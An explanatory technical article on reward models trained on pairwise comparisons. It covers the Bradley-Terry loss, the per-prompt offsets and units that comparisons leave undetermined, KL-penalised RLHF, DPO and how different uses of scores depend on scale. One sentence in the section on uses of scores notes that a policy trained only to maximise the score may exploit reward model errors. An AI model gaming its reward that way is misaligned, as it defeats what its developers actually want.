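# Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, and what fixes the scale of their scores

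## How a reward model is trained on comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score for how good the answer is. Developers of language models need one because they have no formula for most of what they want from an answer, such as clarity. But people can usually tell which of two explanations is clearer. So developers collect thousands of these comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of human judgements during training, because people are too slow to judge every answer the language model produces.

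Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known procedure that uses such scores, and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as one of three kinds of training that now follow pretraining. The other two are training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

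### From next-word prediction to one number

A reward model begins as an ordinary language model. In pretraining, the network processes a huge body of text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and at each position gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar of 2009.

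For each position in the text, the network computes a hidden vector, which is a list of numbers based on everything up to that point. An output layer turns this vector into one number for each token in the vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, hidden vectors of 1,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the output layer returned 50,257 numbers at each position.

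To make a reward model, developers take that layer off and put on one that returns a single number. In the standard design, which Lambert sets out in *Reward Modeling*, the new layer works on the hidden vector h at the last token of the answer:

r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, w a list of weights as long as h, and b a constant. Ziegler's team started w at random. For GPT-2, this added 1,280 random weights to the hundreds of millions already learned from text. Many developers fine-tune the language model before turning it into a reward model. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned a model on example answers and then removed its output layer, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). That reward model had 6 billion parameters; OpenAI found that training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

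### The loss, and one step of training

Raters see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. To turn the marks into something a network can train on, developers assume that raters are noisy in a particular way. The assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, which makes the chance of preferring one answer depend on nothing but the difference between the two scores:

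P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. It turns any number into a probability, with 0 going to one half. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Developers then look for the weights that make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, which comes to minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

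loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

with y⁺ for the answer that the rater chose, y⁻ for the one the rater rejected, and log for the natural logarithm. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − σ(margin)), and its size sets how hard one comparison pushes on the scores.

| Margin | Probability of the rater's choice | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
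| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Suppose a user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm at work. The reward model gives 0.8 to the answer that the rater chose and −0.2 to the other. The margin is 1, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and the gradient has size 0.27. If training could move the two scores directly, a step of size one would raise the first to 1.07 and lower the second to −0.47. The margin would grow to 1.54 and the probability to 82%. A second step would change the scores less, and at a margin of 4 the gradient is almost zero. The gradient is largest for pairs that the model gets wrong, as the top row shows. The two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their average doesn't change.

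In a real network, each training step changes the weights, which changes the scores. In the new output layer, the change in w is proportional to the gradient size times (h⁺ − h⁻), the difference between the hidden vectors of the two answers, so anything the vectors have in common cancels. The constant b is added to both scores, so it also cancels, and this loss gives it no gradient.

If 73 out of 100 raters prefer the first answer, the pushes in the two directions balance at a margin of 1, because the logistic function of 1 is 73%. The margin is therefore a prediction of the log odds that a rater prefers the first answer. If raters never disagree about a pair, a larger margin always fits better, so no finite margin is enough. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the condition that keeps estimates finite in the classical model: however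 the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten one in the other. A single strict ranking of the answers to a prompt can never meet this condition, because the last answer has beaten nothing.

Most comparisons in language model data are judged by a single rater. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, sent only 5% of their queries to several raters. In practice, the margins between scores are limited because the network's weights have to fit many other comparisons at the same time, and because training usually makes only one pass through the data, which Lambert describes as the standard guard against overfitting. The size of a margin therefore depends partly on when training stops.

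### One set of weights for every prompt

Raters compare only responses to the same prompt. They never decide whether a good bedtime story is better than a good summary of a play, and no term of the loss contains scores from two prompts. However, the same weights score the responses to every prompt. The data for InstructGPT's reward model covered 33,000 prompts, of which 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and 12.4% were open questions, with brainstorming, chat, rewriting and summarisation among the rest.

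In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, raters ranked 4 to 9 answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The model overfitted in a single pass when the developers shuffled all the pairs together, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged over them. The procedure otherwise treats all prompts alike. A comparison between two pieces of career advice changes weights that also score poems. The data contain no comparisons between poems and advice, so these shared weights are the only thing in the procedure that connects their scores.

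### What developers do with the scores

Best-of-n is the simpler of the two main uses of a reward model. The language model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Neither model's weights change. If four answers score 0.2, 1.9, −0.7 and 1.1, the user gets the second. Only the order of the scores within a prompt matters, so adding 100 to all four would not change which answer is chosen.

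In RLHF the scores do change a model. The language model in training, the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with high scores become more likely. Developers do not maximise the score alone. They maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the model from which the policy started, and β is a number that the developer picks. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted. If the policy has made some answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the log ratio is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points of score.

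*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is that reward models make errors and a policy trained only to maximize the score may end up exploiting them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) write in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. In the 2019 experiments on writing style, raters judged only the style of a continuation, and Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

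Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model trained on comparisons to train a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to summarise text. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on example summaries.

Reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, whereas best-of-n depends only on their order. The log ratio has a fixed unit and the score does not, so β converts between them. If every score doubles and β stays the same, the penalty restrains the policy half as much.

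### Where the method comes from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone used comparisons to build a scale for qualities that have no yardstick, such as the excellence of handwriting. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* supposes that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, so judges contradict themselves. Thurstone calculated the distance between two specimens from the share of judgements that favour one of them. The method needs these contradictions, because if every judge always prefers A to B, the share is 100% and yields no distance. Thurstone chose one specimen as the zero, since "the origin of the psychological scale is arbitrary", and the spread of its impressions as the unit, which he later called "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*.

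Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry came to their model through taste tests. In one of their examples, two judges compare roast pork from hogs on different diets. The model gives each item a positive worth, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its worth divided by the sum of the two worths. A reward model's scores are the logarithms of these worths. Multiplying all the worths by the same factor changes no prediction, so Bradley and Terry fixed the scale by requiring the worths to add up to one, as Bradley (1982) recounts in *Paired Comparisons*. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already published the same formula for chess in 1928. Thurstone's version uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted results are usually very similar.

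Bradley also required the comparisons to be connected, meaning that every group of items must include at least one that is compared directly with an item outside the group. Answers to different prompts do not meet this requirement.

The step to modern machine learning came with Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and picked the better clip. With 700 such judgements per task the robots nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. The two clips in a pair generally began from different situations, so the comparisons themselves tied one situation to another. That link disappeared when the method moved to language models in 2019 and both answers had to share a prompt. (Ziegler's raters picked the best of four answers.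 The 2020 work on summaries used pairs.)

Christiano and colleagues asked raters for comparisons rather than scores mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when scoring. They also tested both kinds of signal with simulated feedback. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the true reward totals, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Ziegler and colleagues report in a footnote that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as such numbers.

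The case for using comparisons is reasonable, but it is thin given how much came to depend on the convention, because the part about human consistency is based on remarks about early trials. Comparisons are also noisy. When choosing the best of four options, Ziegler and the other researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. InstructGPT's raters agreed on 73% of their judgements.

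### Order and distance

Information is ordinal if it gives an order and cardinal if it also gives distances. "A is better than B" is ordinal. Scores of 3, 2 and −1 for three answers look cardinal, since they place the second answer much closer to the first than to the third.

Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the difference between two answers' scores reflects how reliably raters would pick one over the other, not how much better that answer is. For example, if two solutions to a sum are identical except for a typing error in one, nearly every rater will choose the clean one, so the score difference should be large even though the difference in quality is trivial. Thurstone's framework allows for this mismatch. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens in which one gap in excellence is two thirds the size of the other, yet judges notice each gap in 71% of comparisons,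 because impressions of some specimens fluctuate more than impressions of others.

Some raters record how much better one answer is than the other. According to Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Anthropic used an eight-point scale for the early versions of its model Claude, but almost everyone reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the reward scale, so developers choose it. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero, noting that the learning problem leaves the rewards' position "underdetermined". Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT with the answers its raters had written. Each of these conventions applies a single shift to all prompts, and any other shift would fit the comparisons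 equally well. Adding 100 to the constant b raises an answer's score from 4.8 to 104.8 but leaves the loss and every margin, predicted preference and gradient unchanged.

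## Theory: what comparisons leave undetermined in the scores

The constant b is not the only thing that comparisons leave open. Suppose that a reward model scores both career advice and poems. Its scores could change in three ways that need separate treatment:

- The offset of one prompt changes. Every answer to the career question gains 5 points and the poems keep their scores.
- The overall unit changes. Every score doubles.
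- The relative unit changes. The margins between pieces of advice double and the margins between poems stay as they were.

Comparison data cannot fix the offsets, however much of it there is. It can fix the units, but only with an assumption about how noisy raters are and repeated judgements of the same or very similar pairs.

### The offset of each prompt

Take any reward function r and add a number c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For a comparison between two answers to x, the new margin is

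r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Adding a function of the prompt, c(x), to every score leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the margins between scores. The function can be arbitrary. It could be 5 for career advice and −40 for poems, or a fresh random number for each prompt. More comparisons can't determine c(x), because it cancels out of each one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves the same result for full rankings of several answers, and calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

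The argument also runs the other way. Suppose that two reward functions predict the same probability for every pair of answers to a prompt. The logistic function always rises, so equal probabilities mean equal margins:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Rearranging gives r′(x, y₁) − r(x, y₁) = r′(x, y₂) − r(x, y₂). The difference between r′ and r is therefore the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it is a function c(x) of the prompt alone. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and raters judge every pair an unlimited number of times, the comparisons determine the scores up to an offset c(x) for each prompt.

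We can use Bradley's requirement that comparisons be connected to measure how much they leave undetermined. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states that one extra constraint, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, is enough to identify all the scores in a connected set of comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model had a separate set for each of its 33,000 prompts, so it would have needed 33,000 constraints, but OpenAI imposed only one.

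Theorists often leave the offsets out of their measure of error. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove bounds on how fast training recovers a target reward function. Their error measure counts only variation among answers to the same prompt, so a learned function that matches the target except for scoring all career advice 5 points too high has no error.

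### The unit comes from the noise

The usual formula hides a number. Let q(x, y) be the quality of an answer as raters perceive it, and let s be the size of their noise. Then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ([q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂)] / s)

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general account of noisy scores, in which q is an answer's quality and s is the scale of the noise in raters' judgments. The derivation sets s to 1. Comparisons can fix only the ratio of q to s, because doubling both leaves every probability the same. A one-point difference in score is therefore the difference in quality at which raters prefer the better answer 73% of the time. If a developer hired raters whose judgments had half the noise, all the differences in score would double, even though the answers were the same.

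If the noise level s is the same for all prompts, its value only sets the unit in which scores are measured. But suppose s is 0.5 when raters judge solutions to arithmetic problems and 2 when they judge poems. A quality gap of 1 then produces a margin of 2 between the solutions and 0.5 between the poems, so raters choose the better solution 88% of the time and the better poem 62% of the time. A standard reward model assigns a larger gap to the solutions, even though the two gaps are equal. Setting s to 1 everywhere amounts to assuming that raters are equally noisy on every prompt.

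*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises the usual training for learning only the score and ignoring the variation in raters' evaluations, and suggests adding a learned variance. That could help if the noise differs between answers to the same prompt. But it can't determine how the units of two prompts' scores compare, because doubling both quality and noise on one prompt changes no prediction. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a broader version of the problem. It models raters who attend only partly to quality and otherwise follow defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats. A continuum of combinations of reward, attention and defaults then predicts the same choices, unless the modeller adds further restrictions.

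Even with equal noise, the scores wouldn't measure importance, as the typing error example showed. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) adds that correcting a spelling error could get the same margin as replacing dangerous medical advice.

### One label per pair

So far we have treated the share of raters who prefer each answer as known. But most pairs have only one label, and for such a pair, a larger margin in favor of the preferred answer always lowers the loss.

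A network flexible enough to order every training pair as the raters did can keep lowering its loss by doubling all its scores, so no scale minimizes the loss.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, work out how fast the margins grow in a simple case. For a reward model, it corresponds to training only the output layer, with fixed hidden vectors, on comparisons that some setting of the weights can order without error. Each comparison enters as the difference h⁺ − h⁻. They prove that gradient descent sends every margin to infinity, and that after t steps the weights are

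w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. The direction of the weights settles down, but their length never does. For the pairs with the smallest margins, the main term is log t itself, which is 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million. The unit has doubled, while the order of the answers may hardly have changed. The theorem needs plain gradient descent with a small fixed step. A single pass through the data stops far short of this limit, but the pressure on the margins is the same.

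A penalty on large scores stops the growth. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* notes that a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared scores, guarantees a single finite solution whatever the raters chose. The strength of the penalty then sets the unit of the scores. For a single labelled pair with margin m, take the loss −log σ(m) + λm²/2, where λ is the strength. The loss is smallest when 1 − σ(m) = λm, which gives a margin of about 1.6 for λ = 0.1 and about 3.4 for λ = 0.01. The developer's choice of λ therefore roughly doubles the margin with no change in the rater's judgement. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a penalty based on a KL divergence to keep the predicted probabilities from drifting to 1 and to moderate the growth of the margins.

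Networks pool similar pairs, so the size of a score difference partly reflects how often raters agree. If 73% of raters choose the shorter of two otherwise similar answers, across thousands of prompts, and the network can't distinguish the cases where they do from the rest, the shorter answer's margin should settle near 1. Theory alone doesn't determine how much of a trained model's margin comes from this pooling and how much from the length of training.

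An experiment by Pukdee and colleagues gives reason for caution in reading margins as log odds. They trained four reward models, each a linear output layer on frozen hidden vectors from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from a different preference dataset for each model. They then tested all four on the same answers. The average margin ranged from 8.8 to 11.3, depending on the training data. Read as log odds, a margin of 10 corresponds to a probability of 99.995%, yet the models ordered only 74% to 82% of the test pairs correctly.

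The relative unit also depends on how the network represents the answers. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of a pair's update depends on the distance between its two hidden vectors as well as on the prediction error. A training step of size η on the output layer raises that pair's own margin by

η (1 − σ(m)) ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖²

If one pair lies twice as far apart as another and the errors are equal, its margin grows four times as much. Xie and colleagues measured these distances on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The reasoning pairs were closest together and received the smallest gradients. In one of them, the two answers are nearly identical programs, but the wrong one has a logical error. Raters may be as sure about that pair as about a refusal and a harmful answer, which are much less alike, but one training step increases its margin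 less. When Xie and colleagues gave close pairs more weight, results on the reasoning category improved by more than 5%.

### Comparisons that tie prompts together

Other kinds of comparison would determine more about the scores. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) study them for agents that move through a series of states. Raters compare trajectories, which are whole runs through the states. Each move earns a reward, and a trajectory earns the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted. For each kind of comparison, Skalse and colleagues ask which changes to the reward function would not affect the data, even if the supply were unlimited.

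The first case assumes that raters choose with Boltzmann noise, which is the logistic formula again. The closer two totals are, the more often raters choose the worse one. If raters compare complete trajectories that begin in any of the permitted starting states, their choices determine the totals up to one constant shared by all of them. The individual rewards can still vary through potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state and adds the discounted Φ of the next state minus the Φ of the current one to the reward for each move. These additions cancel along a trajectory except for −Φ(start), so the total changes only by that amount. If Φ is the same in all starting states, every total shifts equally and no comparison changes. If Φ differs between two starting states, comparisons between trajectories from those states change, so the data rule out that choice of Φ.

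A prompt is a starting state. When both answers share a prompt, Φ(start) cancels whatever its value, so −Φ(start) is the free offset c(x). If a rater compared answers to different prompts, such as a piece of career advice and a poem, the comparison would constrain the difference between the two prompts' offsets. The video clip comparisons used by Christiano and colleagues similarly linked different situations in a game.

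Comparing fragments of trajectories determines even more about the reward, because a fragment can begin anywhere and have any length, including zero. An empty fragment has a total reward of 0. If raters prefer a certain move to the empty fragment 73% of the time, and the noise has its standard size, the reward for that move is 1. The same result against another move would show only that the first move's reward is 1 higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward for every possible move, including its zero point and unit. The unit still depends on knowing the size of the noise, since raters with half the noise and half the rewards would make the same choices.

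Comparisons are less informative without noise. Scores of 3, 2 and −1 give the same noiseless choices as scores of 3, 2 and 1.9. With noise, the second answer beats the third 95% of the time under the first set of scores and 52% under the second. Noiseless comparisons of fragments fix the zero, because they include the empty fragment, but leave at least the unit undetermined. In some environments, they also allow any stretching of the rewards that keeps their order and the zero. Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories leave undetermined at least the unit, a common constant and the potential shaping described above.

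Choices between gambles reveal the relative distances between scores even when the rater's choices contain no noise. A rater who scores three answers 3, 2 and −1 would be indifferent between getting the second for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of the first and a 25% chance of the third, because 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2. If the third score were 1.9, the break-even chance of getting the first answer would be about 9%. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over gambles determine the totals except for their zero point and unit, the same two things that differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

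The results for noisy comparisons "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise", in the words of the paper that presents them. They also need unlimited data, so that every pair comes up many times. In preference datasets for language models, most pairs have only one label, and nobody has measured the raters' noise prompt by prompt. The result that noise reveals distances is therefore much weaker in practice than in theory.

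### What reaches the trained policy

An undetermined offset matters only if some use of the scores depends on it. For reinforcement learning, the answer follows from a formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work. For one prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the policy's own answers. Define a candidate policy π* by

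π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for r in the objective cancels π₀ and leaves β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

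Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies every term exp(r(x, y) / β), and therefore Z(x), by exp(c(x) / β), so the factor cancels when we divide by Z(x). Multiplying the scores by 2 has the same effect as halving β, which dividing by Z(x) does not undo.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, the reward model scores them 1 and 0, and β is 1. The exponentials of the scores are 2.72 and 1, so the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 73% and 27%. Adding 100 to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged. Doubling the scores to 2 and 0 changes the exponentials to 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities to 88% and 12%. If the scores double only on poems, the higher-scoring answer gets 88% on poems and still gets 73% on career advice, and no single value of β gives 73% on both.

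A real policy can't reach π* on every prompt, because it uses the same weights for all of them. The offsets still don't change which policy scores best, since they add the same amount to every policy's objective, namely the average of c(x) over the prompts. The relative units matter more, because improving the policy on one prompt may make it worse on another, and the objective gives more weight to the prompt with larger margins. Whitfill and Slocum base an impossibility theorem on this problem.

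Adding a constant to every score leaves the optimum unchanged, but it can make training harder. Reinforcement learning estimates its gradient from sampled answers, multiplying each answer's score by the slope of its log probability. In the example above, leaving out the penalty, that slope is 0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second. With scores of 1 and 0, a sample gives an estimate of 0.5 or 0, and the average is 0.25. With scores of 101 and 100, the estimates are 50.5 and −50. Their average is still 0.25, but it takes far more samples to estimate it accurately.

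Developers therefore subtract a baseline from the scores before using them. Earlier teams subtracted the score of a human-written answer, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as a rough one-sample estimate of β log Z(x). *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shifts the rewards so that they average about zero on each prompt, which helps stabilise training.

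### The implicit reward of direct preference optimisation

The rearranged formula for r has a second use. Put it into the Bradley-Terry model, and β log Z(x) cancels from the margin, because it depends only on the prompt. What is left contains no reward model:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons with this loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the loss, β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward, serves as the score, so any policy trained this way also works as a reward model.

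The implicit reward equals r up to an offset, which here has a definite value. In the example with scores of 1 and 0, the probabilities moved from 50% each to 73% and 27%, so the implicit rewards are log(0.73 / 0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27 / 0.5) = −0.62. The margin is still 1, and both scores are lower by 0.62, which is log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one function of this form.

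But this offset comes from the rule that probabilities add up to one, and has nothing to do with quality. An implicit reward of zero means the answer is as likely as it was before training. If one prompt's answers are all equally good and another's are all equally bad, every answer gets an implicit reward of zero. Comparing implicit rewards between prompts therefore needs as much justification as comparing ordinary scores.

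DPO also inherits the problem of single labels. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes an alternative called IPO, which was proposed on the argument that DPO overfits when raters always, or nearly always, choose the same answer, and that the KL penalty then stops working. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that pulls the difference between the two log ratios towards 1/(2τ), where the developer chooses τ. With τ at 0.1, the target is 5 for every pair. The choice of τ therefore sets the unit, which no longer depends on the length of training.

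### What fills the gap

Every trained reward model does give definite scores, so something settles the offsets. A small linear model shows what. Freeze the network, and suppose that its hidden vector has two parts: features u(x) that depend only on the prompt, and features v(x, y) that also depend on the answer. The score is

r(x, y) = w₁ · u(x) + w₂ · v(x, y)

and for one comparison with margin m, the gradients of the loss are

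for w₁: −(1 − σ(m)) [u(x) − u(x)] = 0

for w₂: −(1 − σ(m)) [v(x, y⁺) − v(x, y⁻)]

Training never changes w₁. Whatever values it had at the start, it has at the end.

For example, let u be 1 for career advice and 0 for poems, and let v be 1 for a clear answer and 0 for an unclear one. If w₁ starts at 3 and w₂ starts at 0, and training raises w₂ to 2, then clear advice scores 5, unclear advice 3, a clear poem 2 and an unclear poem 0. Even unclear advice outscores a clear poem. If w₁ starts at −3 instead, clear advice ends at −1 and unclear advice at −3, and both poems outscore them. The loss is the same in both cases at every step of training.

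The weight on clarity does carry over between prompts. A clear poem outscores unclear writing on another subject by 2 points if their other features match. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the general rule that scores allow meaningful comparisons only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. Shared features like clarity can provide this connection, though the data contain no judgement between a poem and a piece of advice that could confirm it.

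Hidden vectors don't divide so neatly, but the argument depends only on their differences. With frozen features, every step adds a multiple of some h⁺ − h⁻ to the weights, so any component of the weights at right angles to all these differences keeps its initial value. Ziegler and colleagues initialise the output layer randomly, so in a frozen network that component would be a random combination of pretrained features. Penalties can also set what the comparisons leave undetermined. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, would take w₁ to zero, and some developers add a term that keeps scores centred on zero.

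The result is no longer exact when developers train the whole network, as they normally do. A comparison between two pieces of advice changes weights deep in the network, which may raise or lower the scores of all poems together. The offsets drift as a by-product, and nothing in the loss corrects them. Their final values depend on the pretrained network, the random initialization and the path of training. Since nearly all the weights come from pretraining, pretraining is the natural place to look for any meaning the offsets have.

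### Which uses depend on what

Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. Best-of-n meets this condition because it depends only on the order of the answers to one prompt.

Some versions of reinforcement learning sample a group of answers to each prompt, subtract the group's average score and divide by its standard deviation. This removes the prompt's offset and unit, but also real differences in the size of improvements. Scores of 1.0 and 1.1 become −1 and 1, and so do scores of 1 and 11, so a trivial improvement on one prompt counts as much as a large one on another. Normalising still preserves the relative spacing of scores within a group. The top answer gets 1.34 when the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and 1.73 when they are 0, 0, 0 and 10. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models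 for generated video, reports that standard Bradley-Terry training gives top samples larger normalised rewards than training that also includes ties, and that the policy overfits to these outliers.

Ensembles, which combine several reward models, need more care because each model has its own offsets. Averaging the scores is safe for ranking answers to one prompt, since the average offset shifts them all equally. Some developers instead take the lowest score, to guard against errors in any single model. If one model's offset on a prompt is 10 points below the others', its score will usually be the lowest, so the other models won't affect the result. When developers add scores for different goals, such as helpfulness and safety, the offsets again don't affect the ranking within a prompt, but the units of the scores determine how much each goal counts relative to the others.

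Two uses compare scores across prompts directly: accepting every answer above a fixed threshold, and choosing the highest-scoring examples from a pool of many prompts as training data. The loss doesn't justify either use. They can work only to the extent that pretraining, shared features or some added rule has made the offsets comparable across prompts.

| Use | Each prompt gets its own offset | All scores get a new unit | Each prompt gets its own unit |
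|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Same best policy, but noisier training without a baseline | Same as changing β | Same as a different β for each prompt |
| Group-normalised rewards | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed threshold | Changes which answers pass | Harmless if the threshold changes too | Usually changes which answers pass |
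| Ensemble, average score | No effect within a prompt | Harmless if all models change together | Changes the models' relative weight if they change differently |
| Ensemble, lowest score | Can change the choice, if the models' offsets differ | Harmless if all models change together | Can change the choice, if the models change differently |
| Sum of rewards for different goals | No effect within a prompt | Changes the trade-off if only one reward changes | Makes the trade-off vary between prompts if the rewards change differently |
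| Selecting data from a pool of prompts | Changes the selection | No effect on a top percentage | Changes the selection |

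## Theory: which preferences a single score can represent

Offsets and units matter only if some set of scores reproduces the raters' choices, and for some preferences no set does. Suppose raters compare three answers to a prompt and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Scores that put A above B and B above C also put A above C, which contradicts the raters' preference for C over A.

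### The cycle condition

Write ℓ(A, B) for the log odds that a rater prefers A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model ℓ(A, B) = r(A) − r(B), so going once around a cycle gives

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

If the log odds of each comparison equal the difference between two scores, the log odds around a cycle of any length sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. When the log odds around some cycle don't sum to zero, no scores can reproduce them.

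*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* also proves the converse for connected comparisons in which every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1: if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, a single score can represent the preferences. One answer gets a score of 0, and every other answer's score is the sum of the log odds along a chain of comparisons leading from it to the first. The choice of chain doesn't matter, because following one chain out and another with a different total back would make a cycle with a nonzero sum. These scores reproduce every probability.

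In the 70% example, each of the three log odds is 0.85 and they sum to 2.54, but training still produces scores. Each answer wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is zero when all three scores are equal. The loss is convex in the scores, so equal scores are the best fit. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair.

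Even a single careful judge can produce a cycle. *ELSPR* (2025), which studies language models used as judges, describes answers that differ in rigour, vividness and richness. Suppose three answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C in rigour; C, A, B in vividness; and B, C, A in richness. A judge who picks the answer that ranks higher on two of the three criteria prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

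The condition also rules out some preferences that contain no such loop. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both margins are 1. The margin between A and C must then be 2, so raters must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Weaker requirements leave more room:

| Requirement | How often raters must prefer A to C | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds sum to zero around every cycle | Exactly 88% | Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce every probability |
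| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 73% | Necessary for any model with one score per answer and identical, independent noise |
| Transitive majorities | More than 50% | Scores that put the majority's choice higher in every pair |

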